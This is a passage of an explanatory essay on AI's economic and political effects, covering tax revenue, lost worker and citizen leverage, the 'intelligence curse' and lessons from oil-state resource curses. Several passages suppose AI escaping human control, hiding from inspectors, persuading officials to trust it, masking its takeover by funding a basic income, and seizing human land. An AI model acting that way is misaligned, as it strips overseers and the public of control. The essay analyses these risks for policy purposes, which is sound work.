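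If the boom and the loss of control came together, much of the tax revenue would arrive too late. When workers lose their jobs, payroll tax revenue falls immediately and claims for support rise, but shareholders may not owe tax on their gains until they sell. Congress could raise taxes on capital, but that takes time, and the owners would have more money than ever to oppose it. In the 10% row of the table, government revenue rises every year, yet officials would probably feel poorer because the needs of people without work rise much faster. Few of them would want to spend the extra money on AI safety.

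Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for proof that income has shifted to capital could make some policies impossible, as the people who benefit from the shift become more powerful. They suggest, among other things, laws with automatic triggers. For example, help for displaced workers could start when unemployment stayed above a set level, and the state could begin buying company stock when capital's share of national income passed a set threshold. Triggers would save time during a fast boom because Congress would already have debated and passed the law. They would work only if the statistics kept up with events, and a later Congress could still repeal them.

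A government that still controlled AI after the boom would have far more to spend. At 30% annual growth, its revenue could triple in five years without any increase in tax rates. It could support people without jobs and also pay for safety measures that look unaffordable today.

However, wealth would not make these choices easy. The real income of the typical American has risen by more than half in 50 years, yet Dynan and colleagues find little public support for raising taxes or cutting benefits. The government might also become reluctant to restrain the companies that funded it. If AI companies provided half of all revenue, a safety rule that cut their tax payments by a fifth would reduce public revenue by a tenth. Ministers would have to defend that loss every year to people who relied on public money. States that depend on oil revenue face a similar difficulty.

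If a few people owned obedient AI and used it to escape taxation, the government would lose revenue to human opponents. It might still recover some by courting their rivals, blocking their access to markets or working with other countries.

A government that had lost control of AI might see no fall in revenue. If AI kept paying for a generous basic income, as it does in *AI 2027*, the public accounts would look healthier than ever, and the finance ministry might discover the loss of control only when it tried to spend money on something the AI opposed. The government could offer any price for police, engineers and weapons to regain control, but by then most police work, engineering and weapons might depend on the same AI.

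## What happens to people's bargaining power when their work is not needed

Much of the bargaining power ordinary people have comes from what others would lose if ordinary people stopped working. They could therefore lose that power while humans still control AI, long before governments lose theirs.

Suppose workers and owners have to agree on how to divide what they produce. If the talks fail, the workers get nothing and the owners keep whatever their machines can make alone. A simple rule is that the two sides split equally whatever cooperation adds:

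workers' income = (output with workers − output without workers) ÷ 2

| Stage | Output with workers | Output without workers | Workers obtain | Their share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| Partial automation | 300 | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| Nearly full automation | 1,000 | 990 | 5 | 0.5% |

From the first row to the last, output rises tenfold while workers' income falls by seven-eighths. In the middle row, machines have made workers more productive without replacing them, so their income more than doubles even though their share of output falls. Rising wages therefore don't prove that workers will keep their bargaining power.

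Savings or land would strengthen workers' bargaining position. If the workers in the first row could live on 10 without a deal, they would get that 10 plus half of the remaining gain of 70, or 45 in total. A basic income would have the same effect, but only if the other side couldn't stop paying it.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

The same reasoning applies to governments. A general strike soon empties the treasury if nearly all public revenue comes from taxing work, but it costs the government at most a tenth of its revenue if AI companies supply 90%.

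Soldiers and officials have leverage because a ruler they desert may lose everything, even if they are few. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon them. An army of loyal robots would remove that risk. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a government can't treat people too badly if its soldiers come from the same families, and a robot army would remove that restraint too.

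This kind of leverage may be fairly recent. The political scientist Carles Boix argues that industrialisation made mass politics possible by changing where people lived and worked and making them richer. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests that factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike, while states came to rely on their taxes and willingness to fight. The post presents this as a hypothesis because scholars disagree about what caused democracy.

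### Why elites gave people the vote

One prominent theory is that elites gave people the vote because they feared revolution. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) conclude that the rich men who ran nineteenth-century Europe empowered people who were likely to tax them because no other promise to share their wealth would have been believed.

To see why a promise might not be enough, suppose that poor people earn 20 a year and could permanently raise that to 30 by revolting. A revolt can succeed only in certain years, perhaps after a lost war. In those years the rich offer an extra 15, but they stop paying as soon as the danger passes.

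- If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the payments raise poor people's average income to only 21.5, so they would do better to revolt.
- If it is possible in nine years out of ten, the average is 33.5, and the payments are enough to prevent a revolt.
- If poor people have the vote, they can set taxes themselves and get 35 every year, whether or not they could still revolt.

A constant threat of revolution makes democracy less likely than an occasional one. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state long before full democracy. They later corrected the formal result, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes, so the reasoning is more reliable than the exact threshold.

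The British evidence fits quite well. Riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". More riots came the year before the 1867 act, which expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927.

But fear of revolt can't fully explain when elites grant reforms. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that large demonstrations have often failed to produce any obvious reform. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves say British women gained the vote mainly because values changed. They add that this reform didn't threaten to redistribute much from rich to poor, so it is weak evidence that elites will make expensive concessions out of principle.

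### What remains of the theory if AI does the policing

If AI police could stop any revolt, the rich in the example would never need to offer the extra 15. If AI also did the work, poor people might lose the original 20.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an unlikely but catastrophic future in which elites need neither workers nor the public's consent. He writes that even a feudal lord depended on a steward, a blacksmith and peasants who grew his food, whereas a family with enough robots could produce everything it wanted at home. Such a family would also have few sales or wages for a government to tax.

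There is already some evidence about policing. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases helped suppress the unrest. The systems did what their buyers wanted, so this is a case of people losing power to a state that controls its AI.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely heavily on a powerful security apparatus that answers to nobody, and autonomous AI could turn that reliance into a serious weakness. Even if so, a dictator's insecurity wouldn't necessarily help citizens, because power might pass to the AI if the robot army stopped obeying its owner.

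Democracies have already granted the vote, but the theory doesn't settle whether people can keep it once the threat that won it is gone. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that elites can't take the vote back, because excluding people becomes harder once they have formed parties. But France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it away from 2.8 million of them with new restrictions in 1850. Louis Napoleon seized power the following year.

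Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that the threat of revolt is greatest when people have little to lose, as in a recession. Mass unemployment could therefore give people more leverage until a comfortable basic income gave them something to lose. A government might start such payments to prevent unrest, then cut them once robots could suppress it.

### The intelligence curse

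Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain how people could lose their leverage through ordinary business decisions. The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some states with oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. The argument has five steps:

1. A company finds an AI system that does a junior analyst's job faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. It keeps its present staff but hires fewer graduates.
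2. After a recession or a bad quarter, it lays off its junior staff. As AI improves, it replaces managers and then most executives. Competitors that keep their staff fall behind.
3. AI overtakes even exceptionally talented people. Anyone born without wealth loses the main way of acquiring it, while land, machines and control over AI become more valuable.
4. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI and less from workers. Schools used to pay for themselves partly by producing skilled taxpayers, but now they are only a cost.
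5. Companies and governments no longer gain much by keeping people healthy, educated or content. People then have to rely on goodwill.

Drago and Laine don't think this is inevitable. They expect regulation, unions and cautious managers to slow the early steps, and want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. By late 2026, weaker hiring of young workers was some sign of the first step, but the wave of layoffs in the second step had not happened.

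People might also weaken their own position by giving up too soon. In an example from Carvalho, an AI system improves from beating half of all programmers to beating 85%, and students respond by not learning to code. The next generation of programmers is worse, so the system beats 95% of them without improving further.

### Why wages might survive after leverage is gone

People can lose leverage without earning less. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work with enough computing power. In this economy, AI eventually takes part in all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality and live performance.

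In the simplest version, where growth depends on every task and all workers are alike, output approaches:

Y = A(Q + cL)

- Q is the economy's total computing power, and A is the output that each unit of it produces.
- L is the number of workers, and c is the computing power needed to do one worker's job.

A worker is worth the computing power they save, so the wage is A × c. It stays the same however large the economy becomes. Suppose A is 1 and replacing the whole workforce would take 100 units of computing power:

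| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The labour share is also the fraction of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working. In the last row, a general strike would reduce output by 1%. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the future he describes, "we would not be missed".

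Keeping some tasks for humans wouldn't let wages rise with output. If a waiter's wage exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to do the job, the restaurant would replace the waiter.

Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. A competitive economy wouldn't pay the group less than it could produce there, although some individuals could still lose.

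In the bargaining example, by contrast, workers' income fell to 5 because they could produce nothing without the owners. Restrepo's workers can return to the old economy, so his result depends on whether people would still have the land, energy and tools to do so. He accepts that the argument fails if the AI economy competes for scarce resources, but he expects AI to increase their supply. Even if it didn't, he calculates that the total of wages and income from land would rise. That total could rise even if tenants, who own no land, became worse off.

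Drago and Laine are more pessimistic, citing three ways in which Matthew Barnett thinks wages could fall below what people need to live. AI could add so much labour that machines and buildings became the scarce input, and most income went to their owners. Landowners could take a growing share of income. And AI might do the work for less than a person's food costs.

*Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), calls the benefits to workers "much less assured". Restrepo starts his comparison from an economy with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from some, so further automation could leave them worse off. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to avoid paying workers what they add to output. This second problem is more serious for Restrepo's result, because workers gain little from a fair market wage if they can't make anyone pay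 it.

### Objections to the intelligence curse

Many people have political influence without doing paid work. Pensioners are one example, since politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. But workers also have reasons to protect pensions, because many have retired relatives and most expect to retire one day. The example shows that voting can protect a minority whose work nobody needs, but not that it would protect a whole population in that position.

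Generosity would also cost owners less. In the last row of Restrepo's table, a tax of 1% on output would replace every wage. Owners might accept that tax out of decency or to avoid trouble, even if nobody could force them to. But people would then depend on owners remaining willing to pay it.

People could still have votes and courts after their work is no longer needed, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Carvalho's history of the welfare state gives this view some support. Industrial countries introduced benefits to prevent socialist revolutions and kept expanding them for generations. But those countries also still needed workers, so the history doesn't show whether benefits grew because of votes and courts or because of the need for workers.

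Elections could continue but give voters less influence over policy. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models how elites behave when AI makes it easier for them to change what voters want. An elite that needs majority support but doesn't know which policy it will want next has reason to keep the public divided, because a small shift in opinion can then produce a majority for either side. Competition between two elites can reverse this incentive or strengthen it.

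Owners of AI compete with one another, and rivals might seek public support. Competition between parties played a part in Britain's electoral reforms, which each party wanted to shape to its own advantage. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that it was the main cause, since the Conservatives passed the 1867 act and lost the next election. Competition between AI companies would lower prices, but it wouldn't make any of them need workers. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) warns that promoting competition may not be enough to stop companies and governments from using AI against workers and citizens. He blames the way they use and develop AI, not the technology itself, and thinks regulation could redirect its use and development.

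The most basic objection is that the intelligence curse requires AI that obeys its owners even though it can do every job, including designing weapons, commanding soldiers and building better AI. If the owners couldn't control such a system, they would soon be as powerless as everyone else. Drago and Laine take this danger seriously and make preventing AI catastrophes the first part of their plan. Their argument describes what could go wrong if developers solved the control problem, so it gives no reason to expect that developers will solve it.

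### Three ways to lose leverage

| Who loses leverage | What they could once withhold | What might restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, to owners | Labour | Taxes, labour laws, wider ownership of AI |
| Citizens, to states | Taxes, military service, obedience | Elections, courts, divisions among leaders |
| Humans, to AI | Electricity, repairs, permission to act | Nothing that humans could rely on |

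Strictly speaking, only losing leverage to AI itself counts as losing control over AI. But people who have lost leverage over companies and governments are less able to stop them from taking risks with AI. For example, AI researchers can threaten to resign if their employer builds something dangerous, but that threat weakens as AI takes over their research. A government that no longer fears its citizens could ignore their demands for caution. It might also find it easier to shut down a dangerous project, since it wouldn't need anyone's agreement. But an AI would have fewer people to deceive if only a few could make that decision.

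Humans could lose all three kinds of leverage without anyone breaking the law. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon do most of the producing and consuming, and later outnumber human voters. Governments would have to grant robots legal rights that no country has come close to granting, so people would have clear chances to refuse.

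### Whether trade would protect humans from AI

Some people hope that an AI beyond human control would keep humans around because it could gain by trading with them. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything has limited computing power, so using it for one task means giving up another. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses this argument in connection with Restrepo's model.

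Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 100 meals an hour, while a person can make one chip or 10 meals. The AI gives up one chip for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the AI has a use for meals, both sides gain when it buys them from the person for half a chip each.

This shows that trading is better than having nothing to do with each other, but not that it is better for the AI than taking what people have. If a person's work saves the AI $5 a day, but the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth $50 a day to it, the AI gains more by seizing them. Courts and police prevent that kind of theft today, but after a loss of control, humans couldn't make them do so.

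The gains from trade alone would not protect human property. An AI might still respect it because of its goals, or because several AI systems relied on the same property rules to deal with one another.

Trade would protect people better while AI still needed them for physical work. If AI escaped control several years before robots arrived, it would need people in the meantime to build factories and repair power lines, and a strike could do real damage. But people would first have to realise that they had lost control, and then agree to act while the AI was offering some of them very good wages.

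### When people have the most leverage

If humans lose control of AI before the economy speeds up, their leverage over it is greatest before the loss, while developers still depend on human researchers, engineers and electricity companies. Almost everyone's work is still valuable then, but few people have felt enough disruption to use that leverage. After humans lose control, workers might still win pay rises from human employers, but this would not change who controls AI.

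If the boom and the loss of control come together, some workers could briefly become very powerful. Restrepo finds that when AI's abilities are the main constraint, people whose tasks it can't yet do may earn large temporary premiums. Their wages fall suddenly when AI can do the last of those tasks. For example, electricians might be able to stop a data centre from opening even after programmers have lost their jobs. But the electricians would be earning more than ever, and the programmers, who would have more reason to strike, would have no jobs to strike from. If a shortage of computing power held automation back instead, total wages would rise more smoothly and people would have longer to organise.

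If abundance comes first and humans keep control, people can still use votes and courts after their work has lost its value. But their economic leverage would peak before abundance arrives. In the bargaining example, workers get the largest share of output when there is little automation, and the largest total amount when automation is partial. By the time output reaches 1,000, they have little left to withhold.

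*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The same reasoning applies to rules that keep AI under human control. People would have to demand the taxes and the rules while companies and governments still needed their work, before most people had seen the wealth or the danger AI could bring.

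## What resource booms show about wealth that arrives before institutions

Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil wells that need few workers. These oil states are the model for Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse", and researchers have studied them for more than fifty years. People controlled the money in all of them, so the evidence bears on what rulers might do with wealth from AI that obeys them.

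### How a windfall can free rulers from citizens

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. As Smith and Waldner explain in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he noticed that a government that foreigners paid for its oil could expand without taxing its citizens. This made the government more independent of its citizens and gave it more money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

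In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross describes four ways in which oil might keep a country from becoming democratic:

- *Taxes.* People who pay little tax have less reason to ask what the government does with its money.
- *Spending.* Rulers can buy support with jobs, subsidies and public projects.
- *Repression.* They can afford more police and soldiers.
- *Modernisation.* Growth based on oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy.

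The spending is visible in public employment. According to World Bank figures cited in Chirkova's *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (2017), up to 80% of citizens in the Gulf states worked for the government in the 1990s.

The evidence on taxes is weaker. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy. Governments with a windfall also don't always cut taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighbouring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform that gave some a share of resource revenue. The districts that received a share spent more but did not lower local taxes. Clase (2026) reports in *The “Resource Curse”* that, across countries, resource income equal to 1% of GDP is associated with tax revenue that is lower by only 0.2%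 of GDP.

AI could weaken the link between taxpayers and government more than oil usually has, because rulers of oil states can at least choose to keep taxing wages.

### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's democracy score five years earlier. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other crops did not, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and usually produces little rent.

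Oil exports lowered scores most in poor countries. Ross's estimates imply that starting to export $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income had been $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, which makes oil's effect hard to isolate. Researchers can reduce this problem with fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself at other times and so removes the influence of anything about it that never changes. Ross mentions in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect when he used this method.

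Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred their study on such comparisons, using data going back to 1800. They found no evidence that oil made countries less democratic. They also looked at each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them and to rise in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparisons had no control group. Oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more, so oil may have slowed democratisation in the states that had it.

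Andersen and Ross also argue that the effect of oil changed around 1980. Only four countries produced significant amounts of oil in 1949, and foreign companies in poorer countries kept most of the rent until the late 1960s. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

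From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often as oil producers. The difference is fivefold if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers.

The estimated effect is less impressive and depends on which year the researchers choose as the turning point. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the turning point is 1980, but by 4.7 points if it is 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because they average over democracies, where oil seems to have little effect. They admit they can't prove nationalisation was the cause. Lall statistically filled in data missing from the earlier studies and found support for Andersen and Ross's view that oil became harmful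 to democracy after governments took control of it.

Smith and Waldner are more sceptical. They find that since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic while those in the Middle East have remained autocratic. African producers have had mixed results, and those in Southeast Asia have split between democracy and autocracy. They conclude that any resource curse is almost entirely limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

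Even there, Smith and Waldner suspect survivorship bias, meaning that the data include only the cases that lasted. Without oil, a small state such as Qatar might have become part of a larger neighbour and never have appeared in the data as a country. The data would then include tiny monarchies with oil but not similar ones without it to compare them with. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no evidence of a curse. They think oil may even have helped some new democracies survive.

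The evidence therefore best supports a fairly narrow claim, that oil has probably helped some existing autocrats stay in power, mainly after governments began to keep the profits. Ross takes a similar view in his 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, although he considers the evidence robust and Smith and Waldner do not. There is much less reason to think that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships.

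### Why the same windfall helps some countries and harms others

Some resource-rich countries have grown quickly and others have become poorer. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), explain the difference with a model in which ambitious people choose between running businesses and "grabbing" resource rents, for example through corruption.

The quality of institutions in the model, λ, is the amount of rent a producer receives for every dollar a grabber gets. If λ is 0, grabbers take everything. If it is 1, both receive the same amount, and nobody gains by grabbing. Everyone stays in production as long as λ is at least:

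λ* = R / (R + P)

R is the total rent, and P is the total profit that businesses would make if nobody became a grabber.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and 100 people would each make a profit of 1, so P is 100. The table shows what one of them could get by leaving business while the other 99 stayed.

| Total rent (R) | Income from staying in business | Income from grabbing | Lowest λ that prevents grabbing |
|---|---|---|---|
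| 25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 900 | 10 | 18 | 0.9 |

Institutions that cope with a small windfall can therefore fail under a larger one. In the model, extra rent beyond that point makes the whole country poorer. Each person who switches from producing to grabbing also reduces other businesses' sales, which makes grabbing more attractive to the owners of those businesses too.

Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They rated institutions from 0 to 1 (q) using measures such as corruption, the rule of law and the risk that the government would seize property. The effect of resource exports on yearly growth was:

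(−14.34 + 15.40q) × the rise in resource exports as a share of national income

For a rise of ten percentage points (0.1), the formula gives:

| Quality of institutions (q) | Change in yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.82 percentage points |
| 0.7 | −0.36 |
| 0.93 | about 0 |
| 1 | +0.11 |

Only 15 of the 87 countries had institutions good enough to avoid any harm. But the threshold of 0.93 depends on how resources are measured. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, their estimates implied a threshold of about 0.6.

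It is also hard to tell whether good institutions caused the growth. The ratings come from a company that began publishing them in the 1980s, so some countries may have scored well partly because they had already grown rich. Mehlum and colleagues cite other research that tried to correct for this and found similar results, although some became statistically insignificant in a smaller sample.

A windfall may also damage the institutions needed to manage it. The same economists call this a "double resource curse" in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006). Clase describes a recent model by Nusrat Molla, Simon Levin and Elke Weber in which this damage can become a trap. Weak institutions waste resource money that could have paid for schools and roads, so other industries fail to develop. The region then relies even more on its resource, and its institutions weaken further. In the model,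 places with more skills and stronger communities before extraction begins are much more likely to escape, but a shock such as a drop in prices can still trap them later.

### What extra money does to mayors and voters

Towns in the same country are easier to compare than whole countries. In *The Political Resource Curse* (2012), Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues used a Brazilian rule that sharply raises federal payments to a town when its population passes certain thresholds. Towns just above and just below a threshold are otherwise much alike, so differences between them probably come from the money. The government also audited towns at random, which gave the researchers a measure of corruption.

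A 10% increase in federal payments had these effects:

- Auditors were 4.7 percentage points more likely to find corruption, and 7.3 points more likely to find severe cases.
- The share of the mayor's opponents with a college degree fell by 2.7 points.
- The mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points.

Brollo and colleagues explain these results by arguing that theft from a larger budget is harder for voters to notice. If a mayor steals 10 from a budget of 100, the town gets 10% less for its money, and voters may conclude that the mayor is incompetent. With a budget of 200, the same theft costs the town only 5%. Mayors can therefore steal more without losing votes. Politics also becomes more attractive to people who want to steal, so voters have worse candidates to choose from. As this explanation predicts, voters seemed to punish exposed corruption less in towns that received more money.

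Residents can still gain from such payments. Brollo and colleagues mention earlier research that found similar payments in the 1980s increased school spending and improved literacy. Chirkova, however, describes a study of Brazilian towns in which oil revenue was followed by larger homes for municipal employees but not for other residents.

Corruption rose in Brazil despite elections, so democracies that receive large sums from AI companies could have the same problem. But the federal payments did not change who voted or how much the towns needed workers, so the study tests what happens when politicians have more money to spend, not when people lose their economic leverage.

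In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler studied how citizens respond to taxes and windfalls in Blora, an Indonesian district that receives money from oil, gas and the central government. She randomly assigned 1,863 people to different versions of a public awareness campaign. Some made a simulated tax payment and heard about the share of the district's budget that came from taxes. Others paid nothing and heard about the share that came from windfalls.

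In the tax group, 81% wanted to learn more about how the government spent its budget, compared with 76% in the windfall group. People in the tax group were also more likely to turn against the district's leader, but no more willing to contact officials or join a demonstration. In a separate part of the experiment, giving people information about how the government really spent its money raised interest in the budget by seven or eight percentage points, whichever group they were in.

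FORRT, which tracks attempts to repeat published research, records that another team reproduced seven of eight claims from Paler's data. The results support the idea that taxpayers watch governments more closely, but the difference was small, and a single simulated payment is a weak substitute for years of paying real taxes, or of paying none. The finding about information may be more useful. It suggests that a government that relied on AI revenue could maintain some public scrutiny by publishing clear accounts, provided people could still act on what they learned.

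### Spending before the money arrives

A windfall can slow growth even before the money arrives. In *Evidence for a Presource Curse?* (2017), James Cust and David Mihalyi studied countries after large oil discoveries but before production began. In countries with weak institutions, the discoveries reduced short-run growth, which also fell below forecasts.

In Mozambique, for example, explorers found the largest offshore gas field in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. The economy had been growing by about 6% a year, and forecasters expected more than 7%. By 2016, growth had slowed to 3%, according to *Finance & Development* (2017), the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). An audit had found huge debts the government had kept out of its budget, and the IMF suspended its support. Mozambique did not export its first liquefied gas from the new fields until 2022.

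Expected wealth makes lenders more willing to lend and makes caution look unnecessary. But a discovery does not force a government to hide its debts, and Mozambique's leaders might have borrowed recklessly without one. *Finance & Development* reports that countries with weak institutions worldwide grew more slowly on average after a resource discovery than before it.

AI wealth is even less certain than gas under the sea, because nobody can survey it. A government might borrow to pay for a basic income, expecting an AI boom in five years. If the boom took fifteen, the government would have to cut the payments or raise taxes on people whose wages AI was already reducing. Spending on safety carries the same financial risk, but hiring inspectors this year could be worthwhile even if AI never made the country richer.

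### Four countries and the order of events

| Country | What existed before the money | When the money came | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Parliamentary government from 1884; votes for women as well as men from 1913; state ownership of seabed resources from 1963 | Companies found a large oil field in 1969 and began production in 1971 | Democracy continued; parliament created a savings fund in 1990 |
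| Botswana | Elections in 1965; independence in 1966; a 1967 law giving the state rights to minerals | The first big diamond mine opened in 1971 | Decades of very fast growth; regular elections, though one party governed until 2024 |
| Venezuela | A military dictatorship from 1908 | Oil became the main export in the 1920s | Democracy from 1958; average income peaked in 1977; democracy declined after 1998 |
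| Kuwait | A ruling family that needed merchants' money; a merchant-led assembly in 1938 that lasted about six months | Companies found oil in 1938 and exported it from 1946 | Merchants lost political influence; a parliament from 1963, which rulers suspended in 1976, 1986 and 2024 |

Norway, the usual example of a country that prepared well for oil wealth, was late to take its best-known precaution. Parliament created the savings fund 19 years after oil production began, and the government made its first deposit in 1996. During the 1970s, Norway had borrowed heavily against the oil income it expected. But it already had a working parliament, courts and tax service, and decades of experience regulating companies that wanted to use its waterfalls for power. These institutions allowed the country to correct its early mistakes, though they hadn't prevented them.

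Botswana had much less time. Its 1967 law transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the national government in the same year that prospectors found the Orapa diamond deposit. The deposit lay in the territory of President Seretse Khama's own tribe, which gave up a fortune under the law. The law passed before the mine opened, so nobody yet had diamond money to fight it with. Botswana also had older traditions of public assemblies where people could criticise their chiefs.

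Mehlum and colleagues credit Botswana's institutions for its growth, which was the fastest in the world for decades. According to Chirkova, mining produced about 40% of the country's GDP but only 4% of its jobs from the early 1980s to the early 2000s. (Her article says "processing industry", but the context shows she means mining.) So the government kept holding elections and providing services even though its most valuable industry did not need most of its people. They still worked on farms, in offices and for the state.

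Venezuela had oil money long before it had democracy. General Juan Vicente Gómez, who ruled until 1935, granted the early oil concessions. Yet after 1958 the country became one of the most democratic in Latin America and took in exiles from dictatorships elsewhere. Smith and Waldner cite the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that oil wealth had helped keep this democracy stable.

Oil prices fell in the 1980s. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidency in 1998, and democracy gradually weakened after that. By 2017, average income was no higher than it had been in 1961. Someone studying Venezuela in 1977 would probably have called it a success. Mehlum and colleagues even put it in the half of resource-rich countries with better institutions.

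Kuwait fits the rentier theory most closely. Before oil, the ruling family depended on merchants for money, so the merchants could make demands. Once the rulers had oil revenue, they no longer needed the merchants' money. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal which found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. The merchants did not become poor, since the state shared the new wealth widely. Kuwait also began saving oil money in 1953, 37 years before Norway created its fund, so a savings fund doesn't make rulers accountable by itself.

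These four histories can't show that the order of events caused the results. Norway had wealthy democratic neighbours, Botswana had few people and a capable first president, and Kuwait had British protection. Smith and Waldner add that before oil, the Arabian Peninsula had no large class of landlords or peasants and hardly any modern state. Writers also tend to choose Norway and the Gulf monarchies because their outcomes are already known. The cases do show that a country can set rules before a windfall arrives, as Botswana did, and that getting the money first doesn't always rule out democracy later.

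### What carries over to AI

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a danger to democracy when governments took the profits from foreign companies. AI profits now go mostly to private companies. A government that took over those companies or taxed them heavily would have more money for its citizens but depend on them less. That is a reason to decide, before the state collects the money, how the public will oversee it. It is not a good reason to leave the profits with the companies, whose owners don't answer to voters.

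In Mehlum and colleagues' model, larger rents require better institutions, and AI could produce far more rent than oil. Even Norway has never faced a windfall that replaced most of its economy. But competition could pass most of AI's gains to customers, which would keep the rents small and reduce the kind of danger an oil boom creates.

Norway took 19 years to create its fund, but Davidson's forecast leaves only about three years between partial and full automation. A parliament that repeated Norway's early mistakes might not have time to correct them before the companies or officials who benefited became too powerful.

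Oil also leaves people with more leverage than AI might. It doesn't make decisions or replace officials and soldiers, and an oil state still needs workers for almost everything else. In late 1978, a strike by Iranian oil workers stopped nearly all of the country's oil exports. The shah had a large army and years of oil wealth, but he left the country in January 1979. He might have stayed if robots had run the oil fields and AI had commanded the army.

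The Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison, because foreigners do much of the work there and cannot vote. Citizens live comfortably with limited political power, which somewhat resembles life under a few owners of obedient AI. But foreign workers, unlike obedient AI, can strike or go home. The rulers also still rely on citizens to fill many government and security jobs. The history of oil states may therefore understate how much power people could lose if AI did all of these jobs.

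The evidence from resource booms has hardly any bearing on AI that nobody controls. Studies of these booms examine how some people used wealth and what others could do to stop them. Unlike oil, an uncontrolled AI could have its own goals, hide from inspectors and persuade officials to trust it.

Resource booms are most informative about a future in which abundance comes first and humans keep control. If control is lost first, they are relevant mainly to the years before the loss, when governments and companies may already be spending money they expect AI to earn. Mozambique's experience suggests that they could spend it carelessly. The experience of Brazil's mayors suggests that voters might not punish politicians for this, and politicians who face little scrutiny over money may also face little over the risks they take with AI.

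## Whether shares agreed in advance would be honoured

Botswana settled who owned its diamonds before the mining money arrived. Governments and AI companies could likewise agree now on how to share any wealth that AI creates. Such a promise costs little while the wealth is hypothetical. If the wealth arrives, keeping the promise becomes expensive, and the people counting on it may no longer have jobs, which would leave them unable to enforce it by striking. Economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that someone has good reason to make a promise now but will have good reason to break it later.

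Proposals for sharing AI wealth mostly use one of four instruments.

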